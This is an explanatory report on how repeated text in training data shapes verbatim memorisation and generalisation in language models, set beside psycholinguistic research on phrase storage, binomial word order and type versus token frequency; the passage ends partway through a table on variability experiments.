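# How repetition in training data affects verbatim recall and generalisation in language models, and what psycholinguistics predicts

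## What do repetition, verbatim recall and abstraction mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a corpus, which is a very large collection of writing. Any corpus contains some passages more than once, such as licence terms, agency news reports, famous speeches and web page boilerplate. A model trained on a passage many times may become able to reproduce it word for word, which is called verbatim recall. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the opening of the passage. Repetition may also lead to abstraction, which is knowledge the model can apply to cases that were not in its training data, such as a rule, a pattern of grammar, or a fact it can use in new wording.

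Psycholinguists, who study how people learn and process language, have long investigated how repetition affects human memory. Comparing their evidence with measurements on language models takes care, because the two fields count repetition differently and use the word "token" to mean different things. The most important distinction is between repeating one text and repeating the same content or pattern in many different texts.

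### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes some preceding text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). After "So long and thanks for", for example, it might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, it draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

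The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training goes through the corpus, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this token becomes more probable. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

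L(θ) = − Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, tᵢ for a token, and the sum runs over every token of every document. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability was 0.01. A sentence that appears 1,000 times in the training data is counted 1,000 times in the sum, so a small improvement on that sentence lowers the total as much as the same improvement on each of 1,000 unrelated sentences.

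How much a model retains depends on its number of parameters, the size of the corpus (in tokens or bytes) and the number of epochs, or full passes through the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters and a corpus of 825 gigabytes, which was large for public models at the time. A model encounters a text ten times whether it trains for ten epochs on one copy or for one epoch on ten copies. Small experiments often use many epochs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) ran 60 in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, and they note that developers with massive corpora usually run fewer. Developers can also dilute a text, which means lowering its share of the corpus by adding other data while keeping its number of copies fixed.

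Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the long first stage of training, which uses general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that uses data chosen for a particular purpose.

### Counting repetition

Linguists distinguish token frequency, which is how many times a particular word or string occurs, from type frequency, which is how many different items show a pattern. Divjak and Caldwell-Harris (2015), in *Frequency and entrenchment*, illustrate token frequency with all the occurrences of "read" as a past tense, and type frequency with the verbs that change -ow to -ew, such as "throw", "blow" and "grow". "Threw" adds only one to the type frequency of that pattern, however often people say it.

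High token frequency makes a form easier to retrieve, and it protects irregular forms and idioms from change. High type frequency favours a general category, because a slot filled by many different words is not strongly tied to any one of them. Linguists use the term entrenchment when repeated use strengthens a linguistic unit in memory. They call a sequence a chunk when people store and retrieve it as one unit. Much of the evidence on chunks comes from binomials, which are phrases of the form "A and B", such as "bread and butter".

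The word "token" can be confusing because linguists have long used it for every running word of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example sentence with 16 running words but only 14 different ones, since "the" occurs three times. They now call running words "instances" and use "token" for the pieces into which software cuts a text. This report does the same, except in the phrase "token frequency", where it has the older meaning.

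Engineers mostly count whole texts. The copy count of a text is the number of times it occurs in the training data, which is token frequency applied to a long string. Deduplication removes all but one copy of a repeated text from a corpus. A near-duplicate differs from another text only in small details, which makes it hard to assign to either of the two linguistic counts. For example, Zhang and colleagues print two stock-market notices from their corpus that are the same apart from the company, the dates and the prices. An engineer would treat them as one text that occurs twice, while a linguist might see two items that share a pattern.

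### One fact in 1,000 sentences

A corpus could include the sentence "For each degree Celsius of warming, a brass rod grows by 19 millionths of its length" in several ways. It might contain 1,000 identical copies. It might contain the same fact in 1,000 different wordings, such as "A metre of brass gains 19 thousandths of a millimetre per degree." Or it might contain the sentence once, along with 999 others that have the same frame but each name a different metal or alloy, such as steel with 12 millionths, copper with 17 and aluminium with 23.

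| Training data | Copies of the brass sentence | Statements of the brass fact | Metals in the pattern | What a learner could take from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | The wording, and perhaps the fact |
| 1,000 paraphrases | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | The fact, usable in new wording |
| 1,000 metals, one sentence each | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | The sentence frame and the rule that metals expand, perhaps without the figure for brass |

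A learner trained on the copies can succeed by storing the string, since nothing in the data separates the words that carry the fact from accidents of phrasing. Storing any one string helps less with the paraphrases, because only the link between brass, warmth and an amount stays constant across them. A learner trained on the 1,000 metals learns to expect a small expansion even in an alloy that no sentence names, but it has had only one chance to memorise the number 19.

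Experiments with models support the contrast between copies and paraphrases, though less neatly than the table suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had a single biography, which the model read hundreds of times, it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

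To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could barely predict the employer until the word just before it. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, so the name alone was no use as a cue. When the model had trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six details before the text mentioned any of them.

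A model that already has general knowledge learns more from plain repetition. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught pretrained models invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Some models saw the statement repeated in two formats. Others saw 24 varied examples made up of rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. Repetition was enough for recall and simple rephrasing. But when a question called for a conclusion, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen, the models trained on repetition often stated the fact but failed to draw the conclusion. The share of their answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question, compared with 3 to 4 points higher for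 models trained on varied examples.

Paraphrases add a little variety to training data. Lee and colleagues distinguish them from auxiliary views, such as a textbook chapter, blog post or forum answer that explains the same content from another angle. In one comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of text, either repetitions of the original documents or views only. The repetitions made the exact target words of factual test sentences more probable, while the views led to more correct multiple-choice answers (42.3% against 37.2% on stated facts, and 50.9% against 42.1% on inferences). A mixture of paraphrases and views beat the repeated originals on both measures.

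### Three definitions of memorisation

Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. They use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. In their experiments, the continuation had to match for 50 tokens.

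The test is easy to run, but it misses some memorised text and counts some text that any competent model would guess. It misses more when the opening is short. The largest model tested reproduced 33% of a sample weighted towards repeated text when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. In the brass example, 999 sentences about other metals make "millionths of its length" easy to guess, even if the model never saw the sentence about brass.

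Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such guessing in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of later passages it could not have seen. With continuations of 10 tokens, about the length at issue in the brass sentence, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Predictability therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so short matches are poor evidence of memorisation, while long ones are fairly good evidence.

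Greedy decoding causes the opposite error. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a training passage that a model reproduced correctly for 36 tokens, until the right token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding took the wrong branch and never returned. Random sampling produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries. Their probabilistic definition therefore uses the chance of producing a text over repeated sampling. If one try succeeds with probability q, the number of tries n needed to see the text at least once with probability p satisfies

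n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the passage above, a 95% chance takes 17 tries.

This measure still needs a baseline for predictability, and Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave open how many tries should count. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of a 70-billion-parameter model, with a newer book by the same author. They found that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, meaning that it gave those stretches a higher probability than any comparable unseen prose. Yet only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries. They now reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise concludes that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but failure to extract does not show its absence.

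Counterfactual memorisation deals with predictability directly. Zhang and colleagues define it as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = accuracy on x of models trained with x − accuracy on x of models trained without x

They estimated it by training 400 models for each corpus, each on a random quarter of the documents. Carlini and colleagues rejected the measure for large models because it requires training so many of them. In the example of the 1,000 metals, the measure would isolate what the brass sentence alone contributes. A model trained without that sentence would still predict the frame but would probably miss the 19.

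But the measure gives the 1,000 copies a score near zero, because taking out one copy leaves 999. In real data, Zhang and colleagues found that among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Extractable memorisation, by contrast, rises with repetition, which is the most widely corroborated result in the field according to *FictionalQA* (2025). The low scores suited Zhang and colleagues because they wanted to filter out common text, but for a study of repetition the measure works only if the experimenter removes every copy at once.

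### Why the difference matters for hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons. Some of it is written down as recipes. Developers can search the training data for a recipe, count and delete its copies, and test the finished model with the recipe's opening lines. Deduplication would cut 1,000 copies of a recipe to one, but it would leave 1,000 thorough rewordings in place. Other hazardous knowledge is skill, such as knowing why a step failed or what to use when an ingredient is missing. This skill may not appear in any single document, but a learner can put it together from many documents, most of them harmless by themselves.

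The closest measurement comes from ordinary computer code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had models complete functions from their training data, then ran the completed code. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model reproduced the behaviour in different text, while a comparison model without that training did not reproduce it. Checks for textual overlap missed over 90% of the functions flagged by running the code. These cases were associated with many variants of the same logic in the training data, which is repetition of content. Code is easier to test than laboratory skill, so the percentages do not carry over, but a search for matching strings would also miss laboratory knowledge reproduced in different words.

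The difference also affects unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Developers specify the task with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model's behaviour should not change. A recipe fits easily into a forget set, but the material behind a skill may belong partly in both sets, since the same chemistry is used in weapons and school laboratories. A model's failure to answer questions about a fact is also weak evidence that unlearning has succeeded. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which later training had left a model unable to answer any test question about a fact it had learned by repetition. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained.

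## How does repetition turn a phrase into a stored unit in human memory?

Someone who says "bread and butter" might retrieve the phrase whole from memory or build it from its words, as they would have to do with a phrase they had never met, such as "bishops and seamstresses". Linguists have long disagreed about how much of everyday speech people produce in each way. Experiments now suggest that people do both, and that they rely more on memory of the phrase as it becomes more familiar. This reliance begins with phrases that are much less common than most researchers expected.

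### Entrenchment and chunking

The linguist Ronald Langacker introduced the term "entrenchment" in 1987. In his account, use strengthens a structure, long disuse weakens it, and enough repetition turns it into a unit. He later compared the process to learning to tie a shoe or recite the alphabet, which practice makes almost automatic.

Schmid (2014), in *A framework for understanding linguistic entrenchment and its psychological foundations in memory*, points out that this account combines the claim that a memory strengthens by degrees with the claim that at some point the speaker stops assembling the parts and retrieves the whole. Psychologists explain the strengthening by memory consolidation and the switch to retrieval by chunking. The two need not go together, since a person could become very quick at assembling a phrase without ever storing it as one piece.

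The linguist Joan Bybee emphasises fluency. In a passage quoted by Divjak and Caldwell-Harris, she holds that each use makes a sequence more automatic, until its parts fuse. English has many examples. "Bye" comes from "God be with you", "lord" from an Old English compound meaning "loaf-keeper", and "gonna" from "going to". These changes took place across a whole community, so they are only indirect evidence about any one speaker's memory.

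Repetition is not the only way to acquire a chunk. Idioms such as "shoot the breeze" provide the best evidence that people store whole phrases, yet they are among the rarest fixed expressions. Schmid considers this an unsolved riddle. One reason may be that people have to store an idiom because they cannot work out its meaning from its words. Young children also acquire chunks without much repetition. They learn "more milk" as a single piece and separate "more" from the word that follows it only later, after "more tea" and "more toast".

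Familiarity does not always make a phrase easier to process. de Souza, Vegner and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of phrase built on the same verb: literal combinations such as "kick" with "door", idioms such as "kick the bucket", and collocations, which are habitual pairings such as "kick" with "habit". The collocations took the most effort to process, even though people know them well.

### The words-and-rules view

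The main theory opposing usage-based accounts such as Bybee's is the words-and-rules theory, which Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman have defended. It holds that people store words and exceptions in memory and use rules to produce everything else. English speakers store "went", because no rule produces it, but they build "walked" each time by adding "-ed" to "walk". The argument for this is that a single rule takes up less memory than thousands of regular verb forms. The theory allows that people may store some extremely common regular forms, but as exceptions to the general method.

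The argument is even stronger for phrases, because there are far more possible phrases than possible verb forms. A memory that has to save space should therefore store idioms and build the rest.

Researchers test the theory by looking for effects of frequency. If people build "walked" from its parts, the time they need to recognise it should depend on how common "walk" is. If they store "walked", the time should also depend on how common "walked" itself is. Morgan (2016), in *Generative and Item-Specific Knowledge of Language*, cites experiments on regular English and Italian verbs that found both effects, so people seem to both build and store these forms. But an English verb has only a handful of forms, which would take little memory to store, so phrases are a harder test of how much people store.

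### Experiments on frequent phrases

In *More than words*, Arnon and Snider (2010) showed people short phrases and measured how quickly they judged each one to be a sensible English phrase. The phrases came in pairs, such as "don't have to worry" and the less frequent "don't have to wait". Arnon and Snider matched the pairs for the frequency of their words and of the shorter sequences inside them, so a difference in speed would suggest an effect of the whole phrase's frequency. People accepted the more frequent phrase faster. The effect appeared across a wide range of frequencies, which counts against the idea that people store only a few extremely common phrases.

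The words-and-rules theory did not predict this result but may be able to accommodate it. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, note that a reader could use the earlier words of a phrase to anticipate the later ones. "Worry" would then be easy to read after "don't have to" because it often occurs there, even if the reader had never stored the four words as a unit. Language models work by this kind of prediction, so a phrase-frequency effect in a model would not show whether the phrase was stored as a unit either.

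A listening experiment helps separate the effects of prediction and storage. Kapatsinski and Radicke (2009), in *Frequency and the emergence of prefabs*, had people press a button when they heard "up" in phrases that combine a verb with "up", such as "give up". Reaction times fell as the phrases became more common, but rose again for the most frequent ones. "Up" is more predictable in common phrases, which explains the fall but not the rise. The rise suggests that listeners were recognising the most common phrases as wholes, which made it harder to pick out "up".

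Pronunciation gives similar evidence. Bybee and Scheibman (1999), in *The effect of usage on degrees of constituency*, studied the word "don't" in recorded conversation. Speakers weakened it most in the combinations where they used it most, above all in "I don't know", which can shrink to "I dunno". A speaker who assembled the phrase from separate words each time would have less reason to pronounce "don't" differently there than in a rarer phrase. But a speaker who had assembled the phrase many times might also slur it, so this is weaker evidence for storage than the listening experiment.

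Reviews of the wider literature reach similar conclusions. *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* (2022) covers research on child language, sentence processing and computer modelling, and concludes that common multiword units play a key role in linguistic knowledge. *Constructions and Compositionality* (Rambelli, 2024) argues that no sharp boundary separates stored sequences from productive patterns.

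### Is it the phrase or the event?

A frequent phrase usually describes a frequent situation. People may accept "don't have to worry" faster than "don't have to wait" because they find the situation it describes more likely, whatever the wording. The same explanation may apply to "I don't know", since not knowing something is a common experience.

Arnon and Snider anticipated the problem and had people rate how plausible the phrases were. They found no difference between the frequent and the less frequent phrases. But Morgan and Levy point out that the ratings were very high throughout, which left little room for a difference to show.

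Comparing groups of people does not settle the question either. Divjak and Caldwell-Harris describe two such studies. In one, nurses, law students and engineers each responded faster to words from their own field. In the other, religious Jews processed religious phrases faster than secular Jews did. These results show that a person's own history affects processing speed, so frequent words are not easy merely because they tend to be short or easy to picture. But a nurse has also seen more syringes than an engineer has, so the comparison does not separate experience of language from experience of the world.

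Binomials such as "bread and butter" avoid this problem. The reversed form, "butter and bread", contains the same words and describes the same thing, so any difference between the two must come from the order. Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and van Heuven (2011), in *Seeing a phrase "time and again" matters*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences containing "bride and groom" or "groom and bride", and found that they read the usual order faster.

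Even this result has two possible explanations. Readers may have met "bride and groom" more often than "groom and bride", or they may be following general tendencies of English, such as putting the more common word first. Morgan and Levy designed their experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

### Binomials in the laboratory

Morgan and Levy first estimated which word order someone would prefer in a phrase they had never met. They built a statistical model from seven tendencies that earlier linguists had identified. Shorter words tend to come first, as do more common words, words with a more general meaning, words for more powerful people or things, and words for things closer to the speaker (living before lifeless, for example). Events are named in the order they happen, and English speakers avoid ending the phrase on a stressed syllable.

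Morgan and Levy set the weight of each tendency using several hundred binomials from text corpora, counting each one once, however often it occurred. Otherwise a few fixed phrases such as "back and forth" would have distorted the weights. In effect, they deduplicated their training data to bring out the general pattern. The model predicted the usual order of 77% of the binomials used to build it, and of 30 of 42 others.

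The test material consisted of those 42 familiar binomials and 42 new ones, such as "bishops and seamstresses", for which the model predicted a strong preference for one order. None of the new phrases appeared in either order in a collection of almost 500 billion words from Google Books. That collection leaves out phrases with fewer than 40 occurrences, so the phrases could have been very rare rather than strictly new. Morgan and Levy calculated that a college-age speaker, who has met perhaps 350 million words, would have at most a 3% chance of having met any given one.

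In the first experiment, 75 people saw each sentence with the binomial in both orders and chose the one that sounded more natural. For new phrases, the general tendencies predicted their choices. For familiar phrases, both the tendencies and past experience mattered, but experience mattered more. Morgan and Levy measured experience by relative frequency, the share of a binomial's occurrences that have a given order.

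In the second experiment, 400 people read the sentences one word at a time, pressing a button to see the next word. Morgan and Levy added up the reading times from the first word of the binomial to the third word after it, so that the total covered the same six words in both versions of a sentence. People read new phrases faster in the order that the general tendencies favoured. They read familiar phrases faster in the more frequent order, and the general tendencies had no detectable effect on those phrases.

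These results are hard to reconcile with a strict words-and-rules theory. English grammar allows "butter and bread", so if people assembled familiar binomials afresh each time, the general tendencies should have governed their order too. The event explanation also fails, because reversing the nouns leaves the event unchanged. In the reading experiment, the tendencies lost their influence as phrases became familiar, but in the choice task the difference between new and familiar phrases was not significant.

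The experiments also do not show what form the general knowledge takes. In Morgan's example, a speaker who has never said "bread and Marmite" might apply a stored rule that puts the main food before the condiment, or might notice the resemblance to "bread and butter" and "bread and jam". Either would produce the same order. Some usage-based linguists, including Bybee, accept only generalisation by resemblance.

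### A Bayesian account

Pinker bases his argument for rules on the limits of memory. Morgan argues that even a person with unlimited memory and processing speed should combine general knowledge with knowledge of particular phrases, because experience is limited. If someone has met a phrase in an unusual order only once, they shouldn't trust that case completely, because it might have been a slip of the tongue, but they should take the order into account after hundreds of cases.

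Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two sources. A learner begins with a prior, which is an expectation held before seeing any evidence about the case at hand, and revises it as evidence comes in. For binomials, the general tendencies supply the prior and past sightings supply the evidence. The learner's expected preference for the order "A and B" is then

p = (w × m + k) / (w + n)

where m is the preference that the general tendencies give, w is the weight of that prior expressed as a number of sightings, n is the number of times the learner has met the phrase in either order, and k is the number of times it was "A and B".

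Morgan uses a prior of 0.6 with a weight of ten sightings in some of her simulations. Suppose a phrase with this prior actually occurs as "A and B" only 20% of the time:

| Sightings of the phrase | Of these, "A and B" | Expected preference for "A and B" | Share of the prior in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.24 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 1% |

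With ten sightings, the calculation is (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.40. With 1,000, it is (6 + 200) / 1,010, or about 0.20. The proportion in the evidence is one in five at every step after the first, so only the amount of evidence changes. As it grows, the learner becomes more willing to depart from the general pattern. The learner does not switch from building the phrase to retrieving it at any particular number of sightings.

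The account also explains why exceptions survive mainly among frequent phrases. English speakers have a strong tendency to name men before women, but "ladies and gentlemen" has kept the opposite order because people hear it often enough to learn it. Most speakers would not hear a rare phrase often enough to learn an order that goes against this tendency.

### Phrases of intermediate frequency

The experiments of 2016 covered only very frequent phrases and apparently new ones, so they could not show whether the change is gradual. For her dissertation, Morgan ran a further choice experiment with 88 people and 48 binomials that spanned the whole range. She estimated how strongly each source of knowledge predicted people's choices, with higher numbers for a stronger influence:

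| Frequency of the binomials | Number of binomials | Influence of general tendencies | Influence of past experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 6 | 5.58 | none possible |
| Low | 14 | 2.42 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 14 | 1.69 (not significant) | 3.33 |
| High | 14 | 0.45 (not significant) | 6.48 |

The two influences move in opposite directions, as the formula predicts. An analysis of all 48 binomials together gave the same result. But each group is small, and a software error spoiled Morgan's attempt to choose phrases for which general tendencies and past experience conflicted. She corrected the error in the analysis, but the phrases had already been chosen.

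Later work confirmed one half of this pattern and cast doubt on the other. In *Productive knowledge and item-specific knowledge trade off as a function of frequency* (2024), Morgan and Levy again found that experience with a particular phrase mattered more as its frequency rose, but that it still mattered for binomials that occur less than once in ten million words. A college-age speaker who has encountered 350 million words would have met such a phrase fewer than 35 times.

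An influence at this level is expected under the Bayesian account, but it would be surprising if people stored only very common phrases. If the prior is worth ten encounters, experience counts for half of the result after ten encounters and nearly four-fifths after 35. The true weight of the prior is uncertain because Morgan chose ten for a simulation and did not measure it in individual people.

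It is less clear whether the influence of general tendencies fades as a phrase becomes more common. Morgan's earlier work found that it does, but *Generative knowledge and item-specific knowledge trade off as a function of frequency* (Morgan and Levy, 2023), a preprint, reports a consistent influence from very rare phrases to very common ones. That result does not fit the simple formula well, since the formula leaves the prior a share of only 1% after someone has seen a phrase 1,000 times. People may sometimes build even a very familiar phrase afresh, a possibility that Morgan and Levy left open in 2016. Whatever the reason, learning a phrase by heart does not seem to stop people from applying what they know about the language in general.

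### From small preferences to fixed phrases

More frequent binomials also tend to have stronger preferences for one word order, which the formula does not explain. In printed English, "radio and television" outnumbers "television and radio" by only 63 to 37, while "bread and butter" outnumbers the reverse by 99 to 1. Morgan and Levy (2015), in *Modeling idiosyncratic preferences*, found this pattern among 594 binomials. The general tendencies alone would put most binomials near an even split.

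A learner who follows the formula moves towards the proportions in the evidence without exaggerating them. Morgan therefore simulated chains of learners, each learning from phrases the previous one had produced. When the learners simply reproduced the preferences they had inferred, a phrase's frequency did not affect how fixed its order became.

She then gave every learner a slight bias towards using the more common order even more often. The bias was the same for all phrases, but its effect depended on how frequent the phrase was. Each learner heard too few examples of a rare phrase to pick up the exaggerated preference, so the prior pulled it back. With frequent phrases, the exaggeration passed from one learner to the next and grew. For suitable strengths of the prior and the bias, the simulated preferences had much the same distribution as those in real text.

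Such a bias can be sensible. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 70% of throws is right only 58% of the time. A speaker who wants to use the expected order has a similar reason to favour the more common one.

### What people keep after one hearing

The formula counts every exposure, including the first. Many researchers have assumed instead that a sequence must occur a certain number of times before people store it. One proposal for inflected words set the threshold at six occurrences per million words. According to Divjak and Caldwell-Harris, later studies found frequency effects well below that level, and nobody has found a threshold for phrases. They also repeat a logical objection by Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg. If a single exposure left no trace, the count would still be zero at the second exposure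 and at every later one.

A phrase may still need many exposures before its memory trace affects behaviour. In *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, Sachs (1967) played people recorded passages and then asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When tested immediately, they noticed changes in both wording and meaning. After about 80 more syllables, they still noticed changes in meaning, but were little better than guessing when a sentence had only changed from the active to the passive voice. Psychologists took this as evidence that people keep the gist of what they hear and quickly forget the exact words.

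Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg (2010), in *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, found that some memory for wording remains. Their participants heard a text of about 300 words once, without knowing they would be tested, and later recognised and recalled whole sentences from it more often than chance. The two studies are compatible, because memory for wording can be poor and still be above chance. The Bayesian account requires only a weak trace like this, since later encounters can add to it.

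The traces might add up through two memory systems that Divjak and Caldwell-Harris describe. A fast system, centred on the hippocampus, can record a single event but soon loses it, so a phrase that is never repeated is mostly forgotten. A slower system in the neocortex changes a little with each repetition and connects new material with what a person already knows. This slower system also favours generalisation, so the same repetitions that strengthen memory of a phrase may help a person learn a wider pattern.

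The timing of the repetitions matters too. When a word appears twice in quick succession, the brain responds less strongly the second time, which probably leaves less opportunity for learning. People remember material best when they meet it at different times and in different places. Several studies have found that the number of different documents containing a word is a better predictor of how quickly people recognise it than the total number of occurrences, although in another analysis the total was the best single predictor. The two measures are closely related, so their effects are hard to separate. If spacing works for phrases as it does for other material, people should remember a slogan longer if they hear it once a month for a year than if they hear it twelve times in an afternoon.

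## Which kind of repetition leads people to a general pattern?

When "google" became a verb, English speakers could say "googled" without having heard it before. They already knew the ending -ed from other verbs, and two kinds of repetition could have taught them it. They had heard the ending many thousands of times, and on many different verbs. Most linguists who study the question think the number of different verbs matters more. They disagree about why, and about whether extra repetitions of the same verb help, hinder or make no difference.

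### Bybee's hypothesis

Linguists call a pattern productive if speakers apply it to new words. Joan Bybee holds that productivity depends on type frequency, the number of different words that follow the pattern, while token frequency, how often a particular word occurs, strengthens that word. *Productivity, Regularity and Fusion* describes a memory in which speakers store whole words and link those alike in sound and meaning. "Played", "spilled" and "wanted" end alike and all refer to the past, so through these links speakers can recognise -ed as a part with its own meaning. Each additional verb that follows the pattern adds links. Hearing "played" again mainly makes "played" easier to retrieve.

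The vowel change in "strung" and "struck" is a pattern too, but it covers few verbs, most of which sound alike, so speakers rarely extend it to other verbs. Bybee adds that a pattern spreads more easily if it can apply to words of any sound or meaning, as -ed can.

Bybee and Newman tested the role of type frequency in 1994 with four small invented languages. English speakers learned 16 nouns and their plurals in one language. Half the nouns took a suffix, and half changed inside the stem, as "foot" does in English. In some languages all eight suffixed nouns took the same suffix, and in others they shared four suffixes. The stem changes varied in the same way. The learners then made up plurals for eight new nouns. Overall they used stem changes about as often as suffixes (50.25% against 48.75%), so they had no general preference for suffixes. But they used suffixes more often when one suffix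 covered all eight nouns, and stem changes more often when there were four suffixes.

Speakers of Old English formed the perfect with either "be" or "have", as in "I am gone" and "I have gone". Bybee and Hopper, in *Introduction to frequency and the emergence of linguistic structure*, report Smith's finding that the two auxiliaries had about the same token frequency in texts, but that "have" had a higher type frequency because far more verbs took it. "Have" eventually became the standard auxiliary. However, in the same volume, Poplack found that neither kind of frequency reliably predicted which form was productive for the future and the imperfect in Canadian French.

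High token frequency also protects irregular forms, because speakers can retrieve them immediately. Bybee (2006) points out in *From Usage to Grammar* that "keep" and "weep" both have irregular past tenses, but "weep", the rarer verb, drifts towards "weeped". Lieberman and colleagues measured this effect over the history of English and found that an irregular verb that is 100 times less frequent than another becomes regular 10 times as fast (quoted in Kapatsinski, *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*).

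### Why a very frequent word may lend its pattern little support

A count of types gives every verb with -ed equal weight, however often people say it. Bybee suspects that the most frequent verbs contribute less than the others. A speaker who retrieves a past tense whole does not use the pattern to produce it, and may not even connect the word with the pattern. In an extreme example, "went" was once the past tense of "wend", but as it became more frequent it lost that connection and became the past tense of "go".

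A priming experiment by Moder supports the idea. In priming, one word makes a related word or pattern easier to use shortly afterwards. According to Kapatsinski, Moder found that very frequent verbs primed their own past-tense pattern less effectively than verbs of medium frequency did.

Rare words may be especially useful to a learner. Someone who meets "unzippable" for the first time has to use its parts to understand it, and so practises using the pattern. Baayen showed in 1993 that the proportion of words that occur only once in a corpus predicts a pattern's productivity well.

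More recent work on Finnish, whose nouns fall into 49 inflectional classes, suggests the same. In *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity*, Baayen, Berg and Mohamed (2025) describe a computer model of a speaker's vocabulary that learns to match word forms to meanings. The model was trained on about 40,700 noun forms, then tested on identifying the meanings of about 14,600 rarer forms that were not in the training data. It was more accurate in classes with many different nouns, and less accurate in classes whose nouns were typically very common. But classes with few nouns tend to consist of common ones, so these two effects are hard to tell apart.

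Most of the evidence has the same problem. Kapatsinski concludes that many correlations link low token frequency with productivity, but that experiments have not yet shown that one causes the other. Several experiments found no effect of token frequency on generalisation.

One explanation for these null results is that the effect depends on how learners assume their examples were chosen. Suppose a learner hears 1,000 past tenses with the vowel of "strung", and they all come from the same ten verbs. If the learner assumes the examples are a fair sample of the language, they should conclude that these are probably the only verbs with that pattern. If they assume a teacher chose the ten verbs and kept repeating them, they can't infer from the repetitions how many others exist. People in a laboratory may reasonably assume that the experimenter chose their examples this way.

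A frequent example could also help people learn a pattern. In "She gave him a book", the word order indicates a transfer from one person to another. Goldberg and colleagues argued that learners get the pattern's meaning from a very common verb such as "give" and learn from rarer verbs that the pattern extends further. The evidence on such uneven mixtures is inconclusive. The link between type frequency and productivity is well supported, but the claim that very frequent words weaken a pattern is only plausible.

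### Experiments on variability

Some patterns connect words that are not next to each other. In "is cooking" and "is working", "is" goes with "-ing", whatever verb comes between them. *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (Gómez, 2002) studied how people learn such connections from strings of three invented words, such as "pel kicey jic". The first word determined the third, and the middle word came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24. A second language contained the same neighbouring pairs but matched the first and third words differently, so people could not tell the languages apart by memorising which words were adjacent.

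Adults did poorly with the small sets and much better with 24 middle words. Similarly, 18-month-olds learned the outer pairs only when the middle word was least predictable. *The Developmental Trajectory of Nonadjacent Dependency Learning*, a later study of younger infants, found that 12-month-olds failed to learn such pairs and 15-month-olds were beginning to.

Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues (2003), in *Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning*, repeated the adult experiment with 60 students and added a condition with only one middle word. Everyone listened to 432 strings over about 18 minutes. With three outer pairs, the exposures divided up as follows:

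| Middle words | Different strings | Times each string occurred | Times each outer pair occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 144 | 144 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 144 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 144 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 144 |
| 24 | 72 | 6 | 144 |

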